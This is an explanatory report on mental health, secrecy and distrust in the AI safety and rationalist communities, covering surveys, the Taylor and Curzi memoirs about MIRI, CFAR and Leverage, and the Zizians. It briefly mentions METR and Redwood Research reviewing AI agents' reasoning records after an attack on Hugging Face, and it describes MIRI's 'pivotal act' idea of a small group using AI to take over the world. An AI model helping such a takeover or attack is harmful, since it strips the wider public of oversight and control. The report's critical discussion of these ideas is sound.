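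Staff also move freely between competitors. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Such moves are weaker evidence of goodwill than joint letters, because a company may hire someone mainly to deprive a rival of them, and the researcher may go for the money. But they mean that many people in competing laboratories have worked together before.

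METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also worked together to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They analysed more than 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers helped, including two whom the company later fired in the dispute over sensitive information.

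## Surveys of stress and mental health

Memoirs describe some severe individual breakdowns. Surveys of people who work on catastrophic risks have found a lot of milder stress, but they weren't designed to test whether distrust causes it.

### Greenberg's 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on extinction risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. Greenberg presented the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours in July 2026, on the day his book of psychological techniques came out.

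Respondents chose the difficulties they faced in their work from a list. The median respondent chose six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
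| Fear of death | 22% |

Of those who answered, 52% said that such problems hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg found that very few had what he would call a clinical disorder, such as major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, and concluded that most people in these fields struggle without having one. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, wondered whether the questionnaires had failed to measure what makes the work so hard.

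In a written summary of the interview, Rodriguez (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 80. In a random sample of that size, a percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction by chance. The respondents also volunteered, and people who find their work hard may be more eager to answer questions about it.

Research on academics gives some idea of how much that can matter. Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, combined 228 samples of doctoral students and early postdoctoral researchers, about 138,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged about 36 in samples of people who were easy to reach and about 19 in studies that picked people at random or surveyed everyone. Other differences between the studies may explain part of that gap, but it is big enough to cast doubt on any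 volunteer survey as a measure of how common distress is. Greenberg's figures could also be too low, because he surveyed people who were still doing the work and so missed anyone who had already left because of stress.

### What it suggests about distrust

Interpersonal difficulties were among the less common problems. If 80 people answered that question, about 22 reported them, while about 54 had trouble switching off. This is some evidence that quarrels are not the most widespread source of strain in these fields.

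This is weak evidence, though. Greenberg mainly asked whether people had psychological challenges, how big and of what kind they were, and what had helped. He didn't test whether disputes over strategy cause distress. Someone who no longer trusts the people who fund their work might describe the result as anxiety, hopelessness or burnout. Greenberg also pointed out that the most common problems aren't necessarily the most severe, so conflict could affect fewer people but more seriously. The published figures also combine several cause areas, so some of those 22 people may work on factory farming and have no opinion about Anthropic.

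"Interpersonal difficulties" can also include ordinary problems such as poor communication. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a post from August 2026, describes a summer at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace shared by staff from many AI safety organisations. Several residents there were surprised by how badly more senior colleagues communicated. Expectations were unclear, and tasks that weren't urgent got forgotten. The post suggests that a field with such high stakes may reward brilliance in an emergency more than dull habits such as giving useful feedback. A junior researcher who spends a week unsure what their manager wants has an interpersonal difficulty, but may not doubt the manager's honesty or strategy.

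### The EA Survey's question

The 2022 EA Survey asked a much larger group whether their experiences with EA and related ideas had made their mental health better or worse. The answers were more positive than Greenberg's results might suggest. About 37% said their mental health had improved, 36% said it had stayed about the same, 14% said it had become somewhat worse, and 3% said it had become much worse.

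More than twice as many people reported a benefit as reported harm. Highly engaged members were more likely to report a change in either direction, perhaps because the movement takes up more of their lives.

The two surveys' results are compatible. Greenberg asked mainly about personal problems, and people can feel guilty and overworked while believing that their lives were emptier before they got involved. Rodriguez told him that she had at first been excited to discover the problems effective altruists work on. Greenberg thought this reaction was common, because such ideas can give people a sense of purpose and a community. The EA Survey also covered many people who have ordinary jobs, donate to charity and rarely think about extinction.

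This survey also missed people who had already left EA, and respondents can't easily know how they would have felt without the movement. David Moss of Rethink Priorities doubted that there was a good outside group to compare the answers with. He thought readers should compare them with their own expectations, since some people believe that EA often harms its members. If those people expected a figure higher than 17%, they have some reason to reconsider, though they should be cautious because the survey missed people who had left.

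### The burden of extinction risk

One explanation for the strain is that many of these people think everyone may soon die. Therapists who treat people working on extinction risks told Rodriguez that their patients can end up in a constant low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down. A manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* thought people in the field could burn out even without working the longest hours, because someone who believes their work might prevent extinction always has a reason to do more.

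Fear of this kind can be hard to treat. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes Bella, an anxious woman who has realised that nobody knows for sure how to align a human-level AI. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel more alone. Greenberg described the same difficulty. Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a worry, and many then feel better, but people who work on AI risk have usually studied the evidence already and found it frightening.

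*Knowing too much alone*, another 2026 post, compares AI safety workers to climate scientists, who grow more distressed as the evidence accumulates and have few people around them who can discuss it calmly. Its author had found no study of whether this happens in AI safety and admitted to reasoning by analogy.

Greenberg's survey offers a little support for this explanation, since 22% of respondents reported a fear of death. But that was the least common problem in the table. The most common problems, such as trouble switching off and feeling like an imposter, also affect lawyers and junior doctors.

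### The comparison with academia

In an EA Forum debate about the survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene suggested that people in AI safety may simply be suffering from the long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers that make many young academics miserable. Bene thought the idea that they suffer because their work is so important was partly true but "also flattering".

Bene had used a GPT model to find figures from universities, and set them beside Greenberg's. They included these:

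- Of 6,320 doctoral students worldwide, 49% reported a long-hours culture at their university.
- Of 302 doctoral students in Australia, 42% often had imposter thoughts.
- Of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work.

Bene also cited estimates that 24% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. Both figures match their source, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined earlier studies. Bene attributed both to nine studies of 15,626 students, but only the anxiety estimate comes from those studies. The depression estimate comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students. The newer review by Dreisoerner and colleagues, which includes some postdoctoral researchers, gives higher rates of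 depressive symptoms (29.8%) and anxiety (29.7%). These rates are at least two to three times those in the general population of the same age.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Greenberg's 54% for anxiety or 29% for hopelessness or depression. The academic studies counted people who scored above a threshold on a symptom questionnaire, whereas Greenberg's respondents picked a description from a list, and many people would call themselves worried without reaching such a threshold. His finding that very few respondents had an anxiety or depressive disorder is a closer comparison. If he used similar thresholds, his respondents were healthier than young academics, about three in ten of whom score above them. But he didn't give an exact share, and his sample was very small.

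Symptom questionnaires identify about twice as many people as having depression as a structured interview would, according to Satinsky and colleagues, so even the academic figures should be interpreted with caution. Results also vary widely between studies. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% of participants were above the cutoff for moderate to severe depression, more than double the pooled estimate of 24%. AI safety can therefore look better or worse than academia depending on which study is used for comparison.

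### Short contracts and repeated selection

One reply to Bene drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. The commenter argued that young academics suffer from bad pay, too few permanent posts and no job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are about as distressed without those pressures, something else must be affecting them, and the burden of thinking about catastrophe is a good candidate.

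Bene answered that many people in AI safety do have those pressures. One estimate from 2025, which is probably too low, put the field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The people who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships last only three to five months or less, after which fellows have to apply for another grant, fellowship or job. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, had recently accepted only 4–7% of applicants. In the one group that MATS had followed for five months after its extended programme, three of the 18 people (17%) were unemployed.

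A fellowship place isn't a job, and one person can take two in a year, so the numbers of staff and places don't show what share of the workforce is insecure. Bene noted that nobody seems to have published this share, and acknowledged that some fellowships pay well. But academics on temporary contracts usually have funding for a year or more, so newcomers to AI safety may be worse off in this respect.

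This answers the objection fairly well. Bene didn't claim that insecurity causes most of the distress, and this doesn't show that it does, because two groups can have similar rates of burnout for different reasons.

Comparing people within one profession gives better evidence. *Postdoctoral researchers' perspectives on working conditions and equal opportunities in German academia* reports a 2022 survey in which 13% of postdocs on stipends or fellowships had fairly severe depressive symptoms, compared with 6–10% of those with employment contracts. The difference is modest, and people on stipends may differ in other ways, such as being further from home. Still, it suggests that insecurity itself does some harm.

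Researchers could make the same comparison in AI safety. If short contracts are the main cause of distress, people with permanent jobs should be much less distressed than people on fellowships who are equally worried about extinction. If fear is the main cause, the difference should be small. A few questions about trust in funders and colleagues would help separate the effects of distrust from those of job insecurity and fear.

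### EA's own ideas and norms

*EA is bad for mental health* blames the movement more directly, arguing that some of EA's principles are incompatible with good mental health and that part of the problem will remain unless the philosophy changes. It is written from a mental health background and mostly does not discuss how much good the movement does. It acknowledges that many of the issues are hard or impossible to measure.

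Greenberg's figures for guilt and for trouble switching off fit this argument. If every free hour could go towards saving lives, people have to justify taking a weekend off. Greenberg thought people also compete for admiration by working hardest, sometimes so hard that nobody admires it any more. Rodriguez had assumed that the only motive for working hard was to do good, but admitted that it was also partly to impress other people.

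In the EA Survey, more than twice as many members reported a benefit as a harm, which is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that the philosophy itself is harmful. The philosophy might still harm a minority who are already prone to guilt. AE Studio found that alignment researchers and EAs score high on neuroticism, which suggests there could be many such people.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a resident who arrived with good connections in the field and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. The resident soon burned out and went back towards a more conventional path. Overwork, social life and identity probably all contributed. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI safety over lunch, at parties and at home.

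A doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College has sought confidential interviews with current and former AI safety researchers about how they find meaning in their work despite expectations of doom and a lack of feedback. Interviews planned for autumn 2026 as a follow-up to the Constellation post would cover how the work affects relationships with family, partners and old friends, and would include some of those people. Neither project is chiefly about distrust, but both could reach people whom surveys usually miss, such as former researchers and estranged friends.

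### Support and the evidence for it

People in these communities have tried to help one another for years. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022) lists sources of support for people worried about AI, and its 2023 update added more. There are also directories of therapists and coaches who know EA, and some fellowships employ community health managers. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* calls for more support, including regular therapy that people wouldn't have to seek out, and estimates that its proposals would cost about $300,000 in total.

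Some of the available help goes unused. One directory lists 80 providers, but a coach who has worked with EAs for nearly five years reported only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences. Satinsky and colleagues similarly found that only about a quarter of doctoral students with mental health problems were receiving treatment, and that common obstacles include lack of time or money and fear of damaging one's career. That fear may be stronger in a field as close-knit as AI safety.

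There is little evidence about which kinds of support work for people in AI safety. The nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups in which members guide each other through cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. It says that results from earlier groups suggest the programme can add four to eight productive hours a week, or up to a fifth of a 40-hour week. But those groups were for altruists in general. Some members would also have improved anyway, because people tend to join such programmes when they feel worst. Comparing members with people on a waiting list would show how much of the gain came from the therapy. Rethink Wellbeing planned to give AI safety workers priority in its next round, due to begin in November 2026.

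Greenberg recommends replacing guilt with motives that are easier to sustain, such as excitement about a project or working with someone else. His book draws on more than 100 popular self-help books and over 20 types of therapy, and he and his co-author looked at the evidence for its techniques. That evidence comes from people in general, and someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may respond differently. According to Rodriguez, some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. The work may have helped, but people may also start projects because they already feel better.

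None of this would help much if someone's distress comes from a dispute with a manager or funder. A support group of colleagues is a risky place to complain about one of them. An outside therapist is safer, but a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to explain the dispute.

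## Memoirs of mental breakdown around MIRI, CFAR and Leverage

In October 2021, two former researchers published long accounts of severe mental distress, which surveys of current staff tend to miss. Zoe Curzi wrote about the psychology group Leverage Research. After reading Curzi's essay, Jessica Taylor described her experiences at and around MIRI. Both had worked among people who thought a small group might have to save the world and who were wary of letting information out. Former colleagues have disputed parts of both accounts, and the fiercest argument has been over what made Taylor ill.

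### Taylor's years at MIRI

In 2015 Taylor chose MIRI over a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment was more important. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she writes that the research was great fun for a time. She did some of her best work then, including her contribution to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. She also made many lasting friends. She had heard people call MIRI a cult, but she didn't mind an unusual ideology if it was reasonable.

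The mood changed in early 2017. At a conference that year, another attendee told Taylor that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years. MIRI's and CFAR's leaders also shortened their timelines. MIRI then became very secretive, about a year before it announced its policy of keeping most research private. By Taylor's account, researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

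Taylor doubted that AI was so close and wanted to write a blog post estimating when it would arrive. Others discouraged her, on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. Somebody told her that to disagree about timelines she must think herself a better judge of reasoning than Eliezer Yudkowsky. (She later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that argument.)

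MIRI's leaders also talked about needing a plan to make the whole future safe. In one version, a limited AI would design nanotechnology that people would use to make a working copy of a human mind. A small group that included the copy could then take over the world, a kind of pivotal act. Taylor noticed ways in which each of the other people working on alignment fell short, and gradually concluded that solving the problem was her special responsibility.

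She began to feel guilty about writing anything even mildly critical of the community. She also feared retaliation, and had fantasies in which a MIRI executive assassinated her. She calls this a cognitive error and says she would have bet heavily at the time against it happening, but the people around her didn't do much to calm her. When she mentioned possibly blowing the whistle on MIRI, an acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking American military secrets.

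Taylor left MIRI in June 2017 and had a breakdown three or four months later. *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), her second account, published in December 2021, describes the events in order. She took a psychedelic drug, lost three nights of sleep and started to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week while she got worse. She came to believe that she was evil, that she had destroyed parts of the world and that she might harm people by moving, so for days she hardly moved. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was then severely depressed for months.

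She connects the delusions to her job. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world, so she didn't find it surprising that she came to believe she could do the same with her thoughts.

Taylor corrected the first post as people replied, adding that the small group in the plan needn't have been MIRI and that copying a mind was only an example. She had also reported that a CFAR instructor said yes when she asked if the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. She later added a reply from Anna Salamon, who led CFAR at the time, that some people did have that plan but that CFAR usually accepted people who didn't want to change. Taylor still didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia, and she thought the job had been good for her career.

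### The dispute over Vassar and drugs

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, commented under the first post that Taylor had left out an important fact, which was that she had belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had since come to regard it as corrupt. Alexander alleged that this circle tried to free people from a conformist society through gruelling conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs. He thought the combination of drugs and suspicion had caused a series of psychoses, and that these people were connected to MIRI and CFAR mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from the same social network. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for every point. He also wrote that Vassar had been kind to him and didn't cause psychosis on purpose.

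Many readers decided that Alexander's comment settled the matter. Taylor's post had scored more than 200 before the comment appeared. By December the post had dropped to 61, while the comment was at 382. Yudkowsky wrote that, if Alexander was right, Taylor had knowingly left out facts that would have made her story look very different.

After talking to Vassar, who disagreed with him, Alexander added an update to his comment. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. Some of the people there had been under Vassar's influence, but Vassar might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread, and Vassar still denied it. The update was a large retreat from the original comment, which had presented the psychoses as the work of Vassar's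 circle.

Taylor answered the comment point by point in *Occupational Infohazards*. She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. She had already sensed that people around her were behaving harmfully, and it was a relief to discuss this with him. Alexander had said that the circle discouraged people from seeking treatment, but after trying to help her at home for a week, her friends decided to send her to a psychiatric hospital, and they were in touch with Vassar when they did so. Vassar did suggest a medicine for her sleeplessness that made the psychosis worse, though she considered it a reasonable guess.

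Taylor also cited three other people who had been psychotic and had some connection to Vassar. One blamed casual drug use, which Vassar had criticised, and another said Vassar had nothing to do with it. The third said Vassar had been central to his delusions, but the two had rarely spoken, and he listed extreme physical and mental stress among the causes. Taylor guessed that Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares had each contributed more to her own breakdown than Vassar had, though she called this highly uncertain. She thought the way the whole group worked mattered more than any individual.

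In her view the worst problem was having frightening ideas and not being able to talk about them. Her job included thinking about AI strategy, and at MIRI this meant considering scenarios including a future AI that tortured enormous numbers of people. She also says that Soares told her the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraged her to work out for herself how to put them together. She took this to mean that MIRI knew how to build it. In an ordinary laboratory she could have asked him what he knew, or discussed it with a colleague. Soares later replied that he hadn't meant to suggest the idea was highly probable and hadn't expected either of them to produce a design that worked.

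The secrecy rules also made Taylor doubt people's motives, including her own. If your colleagues mean well, giving them more information should generally help, so a rule against sharing it makes more sense if some of them mean harm. She says this is partly why she spent so much time before and during her psychosis asking whether she had bad motives. She also couldn't check whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information she needed for that was secret too.

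Taylor and Alexander may both be partly right. The drug and the lost sleep are a better explanation than MIRI's rules for why Taylor fell ill that autumn, since she had left MIRI months before. Her job better explains why, while ill, she believed that she had terrible power and that everybody was covering something up. But this isn't strong evidence that the job caused the illness, because psychotic delusions often draw on whatever has been on a person's mind.

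Alexander's theory also has weaknesses. According to one of the people who had a breakdown, Vassar said he deliberately sought out people with an unusual type of personality. If such people are more likely to become psychotic anyway, cases would cluster around Vassar even if he had no effect on anyone. Taylor also pointed out that Alexander was crediting Vassar with the power to drive people mad by talking to them, or even to people who knew them. Leverage's members had believed something similar about one another, and rationalists were making fun of them for it. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". Another commenter saw no contradiction, because a few people might have far more influence over others than everyone else does.

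The dispute has not died down. A post on the EA Forum made further accusations against Vassar's circle in 2026.

### How many people broke down

Both sides accept that there was a cluster of breakdowns, but neither can say how unusual it was. Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She later learned of another former MIRI employee who had become psychotic without much involvement with Vassar.

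At least four people, including Taylor, were hospitalized over roughly two years. That would be an alarming 4% of a social circle of 100, but only 0.4% of a circle of 1,000, and nobody knows which size is closer to the truth. Taylor and Alexander also decided who counted as part of the circle after they knew who had fallen ill. It is easy to include a distant acquaintance who had a breakdown and forget the dozens of equally distant acquaintances who stayed well.

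A fair test would compare everyone who worked at MIRI or CFAR or attended their events in, say, 2016 with people at a start-up or in a mathematics department who were the same age and had similar psychiatric histories and drug use. Taylor believes ordinary companies do a lot of psychological damage. She wrote that a friend who had risen high in Google's management seemed worse off than she was.

### Replies from MIRI and CFAR

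Soares replied publicly to the first post, although he worried that criticism from a former employer might deter others from speaking up. He was sorry about Taylor's bad experience, praised her research and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But he recognised several of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. He wouldn't have said that MIRI "must" use an AI to copy a human mind. He said this was his best concrete idea at the time, but he wasn't very confident in it, and by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. He remembered regular misunderstandings of this kind with Taylor before she left. She thanked him and linked to his comment from her post.

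Soares's reply makes the plan sound less sinister, but the plan would still have let a small group decide the future of the world. He said he regularly urged every team trying to build human-level AI to think concretely about pivotal acts. He didn't go through the old conversations one by one or mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

CFAR came up mainly because of "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix unhelpful habits of mind. Taylor said that Salamon did a lot of it and that senior people debugged junior ones, which made it hard to separate help from power. A pseudonymous commenter claimed that junior staff could hardly avoid being debugged and that psychedelic use had spread from CFAR's leaders to the rest of the staff.

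A CFAR employee from 2016 to 2020 answered that this "does not reflect my personal experience at all". To the employee, several of the claims seemed flatly false, and others badly distorted something true. The employee said that CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 staff, who took turns leading projects. The employee could easily refuse a session with Salamon, had a deep conversation with her only about once every four months, and never felt any pressure to take drugs. Salamon had warned that psychedelics were destabilising. As far as the employee knew, nobody on CFAR's staff had become psychotic during or after their time there. The employee admitted deferring to Salamon too readily at first, and knew of a few colleagues whose sessions had been more difficult.

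The accounts can't all be right about CFAR in general, but people in the same small office can have very different experiences, depending on their confidence and how much they need the job. The employee's denial about psychosis is hard to compare with Taylor's list, which mostly concerned MIRI staff and event attendees.

Salamon conceded more than the employee did. In a comment that *Occupational Infohazards* quotes, she wrote that she had chosen what to say "in a way that was more manipulative than I let on", and that she had hoarded information to have more control over what other people could do to CFAR's plans, but that she hadn't said things she believed to be false. She thought her colleagues went along with it partly because they hoped she was doing something good and partly because it made them all feel important. Her admission, as head of the organisation, is much better evidence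 than a rumour, and it supports Taylor's claim that Taylor's suspicions weren't all a symptom of illness.

Taylor and Salamon remember another conversation differently. By Taylor's account, Salamon objected to Vassar's talk because it was making someone at MIRI think less of Yudkowsky, and because people who disagreed about who their leaders were would lose motivation. Years later, Salamon said she had been worried about bias, since Vassar only ever pushed people's opinions down.

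Other readers were angry that Taylor had compared MIRI with Leverage at all. One of Curzi's friends thought the comparison trivialized what Curzi had gone through and distracted from it just as former members were starting to talk. A writer who had worked for both CFAR and MIRI, and was close to about half of CFAR's staff, was very confident that Leverage had harmed more people and in a different way. This writer also noted that CFAR and MIRI employees were openly trying to work out what had happened, while Leverage's employees were protecting its reputation. Someone else pointed out that far more people had some experience of CFAR, so more of them could comment.

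### Curzi's account of Leverage Research

Curzi's essay, *My Experience with Leverage Research*, came out on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum. Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* is the fullest history of the group. It is a fact-checked article that draws on interviews with the founder, Geoff Anders, and many former employees.

Anders believed that the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a poor understanding of human behaviour. He developed a theory that people act to achieve a few basic goals, and a technique called "charting", in which someone's beliefs were diagrammed and then changed. Staff practised it on themselves and one another. In 2017 Anders told the investor Peter Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters" who excelled in their fields.

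Many employees lived together in an Oakland building that Leverage's leaders controlled. Colleagues acted as one another's therapists, usually without training, and some were also one another's lovers or bosses. Recruits were warned that the techniques appeared to cause side effects such as paranoia and severe depression. Some staff took up "bodywork", a form of therapeutic touch, and began to have panic attacks, headaches and strange mental images that several people seemed to share. In July 2018 one researcher called a meeting about these dangers and recommended slowing down. She says Anders rebuked her for making colleagues less willing to experiment. He says he thought she and her friends were trying to keep bodywork to themselves.

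By the end of that year, some members believed that harmful mental "objects" could pass from person to person like germs, and a few called these objects demons. One man's colleagues told him he was infecting them and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left his subgroup. Anders broke up most of the organisation in 2019.

Curzi wrote that she spent months in near constant terror that others would invade her mind, and that on most nights she prayed for hours to get rid of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues. *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, a supplement to the essay, describes what happened after she left in 2019. She slept badly and had panic attacks. She kept trying to debug herself and blamed herself when it didn't work, because she thought she had trained with the best in the world. She distrusted therapists, partly because she thought anyone without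 Leverage's tools must be a fraud, and she needed about a year before she could get through a session without feeling intensely detached from herself. She went home to her family for three months, and her mother said she didn't smile or laugh for the first two.

Curzi was also afraid to talk about any of it, in case the wrong thoughts summoned a demon. At MIRI, Taylor had worried that publishing the wrong ideas could bring dangerous AI closer. The two beliefs are very different, but each gave its holder a reason not to ask an outsider whether it was true.

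Curzi acknowledges in the supplement that she still has some memory loss. When a friend told her she needed specific examples, she tried to supply them, but the memories stopped her from writing for three days. The memory loss is a reason to be careful with exact words and dates, though it hardly affects her description of how she felt.

Others kept quiet for more ordinary reasons. Departing staff had signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the group. A critic who first wrote about Leverage anonymously in 2018 explained in the discussion of *Zoe Curzi's experience with Leverage Research* that he had wanted to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. When he commented under his own name in 2021, he immediately received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who he was.

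### What other members said

Many of Curzi's former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported her, and some were grateful that she had broken the silence. But many thought she had got things wrong about other people. Some agreed that members had used the word "séances", as she had written, but felt she misrepresented what they were doing. One person from her working group said much of what she described was "diametrically opposed" to what they thought had happened.

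Curzi had also written that she believed at least one member had a breakdown, apparently meaning a psychotic one. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely meant, who denied it, and that person's boss, who said the person had done their job normally throughout. Laurenson concluded that there was little evidence of psychotic breaks at Leverage. Oliver Habryka, a former intern there, disagreed and said that several people clearly had what he would call psychotic breaks. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a psychotic break, since Laurenson gave weight to the lack of any professional diagnosis and Habryka was going by what he saw.

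Laurenson had unusually good access but also had ties to the subject. One of Laurenson's main sources is a close friend, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the work. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, also gave Leverage its first $100,000. Curzi declined to comment for the article.

Some former members of Leverage defend the project itself. Its former head of operations wrote that untrained people had discovered a remarkable amount about the mind in a few years. An effective altruist who knew some of the founders read the published research and found nothing to support this. He thought the group had stopped trying to explain itself to outsiders and so lost any way to find out whether its discoveries were new or true. He and Anders bet $100, to go to charity, on whether a Leverage paper based on the old research will have 100 outside citations by October 2032.

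Leverage offered to pay back employees' spending on therapy, and in April 2022 it published the results of an inquiry into people's experiences there.

### The claim that Leverage wanted control

An anonymous post from September 2021, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, alleged that the group's stated purpose was to build up power and then take over the government of the United States or the world to improve it. Members supposedly believed that nobody outside the group had any real chance of saving the world. Another anonymous former employee replied that this didn't match their experience. Anders has shown Laurenson a chart of his life plan, which is ambitious but isn't a plan for a coup. Its steps include determining "the path to the best society" and amassing enough resources, and it ends with improving the world as much as possible.

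Habryka, who had worked at CEA, made a narrower and more serious allegation. When Laurenson's article came out, he complained that it did not mention Leverage "deploying spies into other organizations and trying to take over CEA". He also accused Leverage's staff of telling many straightforward lies. He still thought almost everything in the article was literally true. Long before this, a Leverage representative had complained that unfounded rumours about the organisation were common among effective altruists.

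CEA and Leverage were certainly close. A CEA employee moved into Leverage's building in 2014 and later worked for Leverage. Commenters on LessWrong said that Leverage had largely run the Pareto Fellowship, a CEA programme for promising students, while CEA said in its public list of its own mistakes only that two CEA staff had run it. These facts fit an attempted takeover, but also an ordinary partnership that both sides later found embarrassing. Documents from the time, or testimony from several people at CEA, would help to decide between these explanations. One commenter said they had many bad experiences of Leverage between 2015 and 2017 but never wrote them up. They said both Leverage and CEA had used confidentiality agreements and legal threats against other people, who might get into trouble if the stories came out.

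### What such groups have in common

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, Asterisk magazine, 2025) draws on interviews with ten people who had been involved with groups of this kind, including members of Leverage, people connected with a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, and people who knew the Zizians, a violent breakaway group. Brennan is a rationalist and knew some of the interviewees well, which probably made them more open but also makes the article an insider's view. The article describes the community as a whole as "remarkably functional", with perhaps half a dozen small groups that developed very strange beliefs, and says some of these groups did no real harm.

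Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's early essays attract people who want someone to teach them to think perfectly and then give them a part in saving humanity. Many people who join harmful groups are also poor, mentally ill or cut off from their families, so they have more to lose by leaving. But vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. One man who arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was depressed and out of work and believed just as fervently in the cause, but he learned to program and got better.

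The groups differed more clearly in how people spent their days. People in the groups that went wrong had tense conversations about psychology and one another that could last ten hours, while those in the groups that went well learned to drive, wrote posts and cooked eggs. Leverage showed the same pattern internally. A team setting up a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that did marathon debugging sessions became increasingly cultlike. Brennan found no single villain at Leverage, where a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be lying awake with panic attacks from her own. CFAR mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help, and Brennan doesn't think it ever got as bad as Leverage.

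Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs had done the damage, though many academics who study cults think beliefs matter less than isolation or a controlling leader. Rationalists admire people who act on the full consequences of an idea, which is risky if the idea is wrong and only outsiders could point that out. Several interviewees also mentioned consequentialism, the view that an action is right if its results are good, which can make almost any sacrifice look small next to the survival of humanity. Taylor, whom Brennan also quotes, said that rationalists do hand their thinking over to other people, "but not to the typical authorities".

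Ten interviews can't establish what makes a group harmful, especially as Brennan started with groups that were already notorious, but the comparison with Benton House and CFAR makes the argument stronger than a list of disasters would. MIRI is a harder case because it had the kind of outside task that seems to keep groups healthy. Its researchers were trying to prove theorems that any mathematician could check. The secrecy of 2017 removed much of that checking, and by then Taylor's social life was mostly inside the community, where much of the conversation was about fixing one another's minds.

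## Breakaway groups and violence

Disputes in the AI safety community nearly always end with someone leaving or writing about the disagreement at length, but three episodes have involved violence or allegations of it. Prosecutors have linked a breakaway group, whose leader had accused MIRI and CFAR of corruption, to several killings. The protest group Stop AI expelled a co-founder after an alleged assault. A young man who feared AI allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home.

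### The Zizians

Jack LaSota, a transgender woman known online as Ziz, belonged to the rationalist scene around Berkeley in the 2010s. She came to believe that MIRI and CFAR had betrayed their purpose, and she and her friends accused them of misusing donations and mistreating transgender women. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing masks and robes, blocked the way into a camp in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding a reunion. Police arrested all four. Authorities allege that LaSota later faked her death to escape the charges, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

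Outsiders call LaSota's circle the Zizians. Its members seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to her lawyers' filings, quoted in ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

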